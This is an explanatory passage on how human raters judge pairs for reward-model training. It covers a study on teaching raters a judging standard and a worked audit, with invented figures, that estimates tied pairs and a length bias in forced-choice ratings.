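There are at least two sensible ways to judge a path: by the total points it earns, or by how far it departs from the best possible decisions. A path that picks up a coin but leads away from the destination could be preferred under the first standard but not the second. The researchers tried to get people to use one standard or the other.

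Showing people the relevant number for each path worked for both standards, even when they weren't told to use it. Companies can rarely do this, because they would not need raters if they knew the correct score. Training people to calculate the number themselves also worked for both standards. Changing the question had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for some standards and settings.

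In a new game, people trained to add up points still did so, but people trained to look for departures from the best decisions behaved much like untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this second group was tired from learning a difficult standard and then a new game. Following the taught standard more closely did not always produce a better reward model. In the original game, data from people trained to add up points led to comparatively poor results.

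For AI ratings, a rule such as "if the answers are equally accurate, choose the shorter one" could replace a harmful habit with one the company wants. It would also make indifference harder to detect, because raters who follow the rule will agree with each other and repeat their choices even if they don't care about length. A company that wants to know what its raters prefer should run its checks before adding such a rule. If it only wants shorter answers, it can add the rule and treat the results as a reflection of its own policy.

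The study excluded pairs that participants marked "can't tell", so it does not show whether clearer standards also reduce indecision.

### An audit of 1,000 comparisons

Suppose a company has collected 50,000 forced choices. Each comparison takes three minutes and raters earn $20 an hour, so each one costs $1 and the full set costs $50,000. An audit of 1,000 comparisons costs another $1,000. An editor, working at the same rate and speed, checks 200 specially made pairs for $200. Together, the audit and the editor's check add 2.4% to the cost of the ratings.

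The table shows how it might divide the comparisons, with invented results.

| Part of the audit | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, shown again to the same rater after a week with the sides swapped | 400 | 68 choices reverse (17%) |
| Ordinary pairs, shown to other raters with "no preference" and "can't tell" buttons | 200 | 24 answers of "no preference" (12%) |
| Identical answers, with the same buttons | 100 | 80 answers of "no preference" (80%) |
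| 100 pairs with the same content but different lengths, each shown twice to the same rater with the sides swapped | 200 | Longer version chosen 140 times (70%), with 38 of the 100 choices reversing |
| Pairs with one obviously bad answer | 100 | Bad answer chosen 3 times (3%) |

Raters recognised 80% of the identical pairs and gave the third answer on 12% of ordinary pairs, which suggests that 15% of ordinary pairs are tied (12% ÷ 0.8). The real figure is probably higher, because ordinary ties are harder to recognise than identical text.

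The reversals give a higher estimate. If only indifferent raters reversed their choices, and they guessed evenly, 34% of pairs would be tied. But raters chose the obviously bad answer 3% of the time. Mistakes at that rate would reverse about 6% of choices on clear pairs, and correcting for them lowers the estimate to 25%.

The pairs with equal content show that even guessing is the wrong assumption. When length was the only difference, raters reversed 38% of their choices instead of 50%. If they behave the same way on ordinary ties, the tied share is

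$$\frac{0.17-0.058}{0.38-0.058} \approx 0.35$$

or 35%. The correction for the length habit happens to cancel out the correction for mistakes. Sampling error alone gives this estimate a 95% range of roughly 15% to 55%, so the company knows that ties are common but not exactly how common.

The estimate of how raters break ties is much better. They chose the longer version 70% of the time, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose 35% of ordinary pairs are tied, raters favour the longer answer in 70% of those, and length makes no difference in the rest. The longer answer will then win 57% of all comparisons, and a reward model whose only input was which answer was longer would learn a length bonus of 0.28.

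The company can also use the audit to check whether slow responses indicate indifference. It can compare the first-round response times for the 68 reversed choices with those for the other 332, matching pairs by rater and text length. If the reversed choices were not slower, the company should not use response time to look for ties in the rest of its data.

These results give the company good reason to change how it collects ratings. It could add the third answer to every screen or show more pairs of similar length. It could also spend another $100 on the spelling-mistake test to check whether raters value the extra length. If raters had chosen the longer version only 100 times out of 200, the ties would have made the data noisier without creating a length bonus, and the company could have left its rating screen unchanged.
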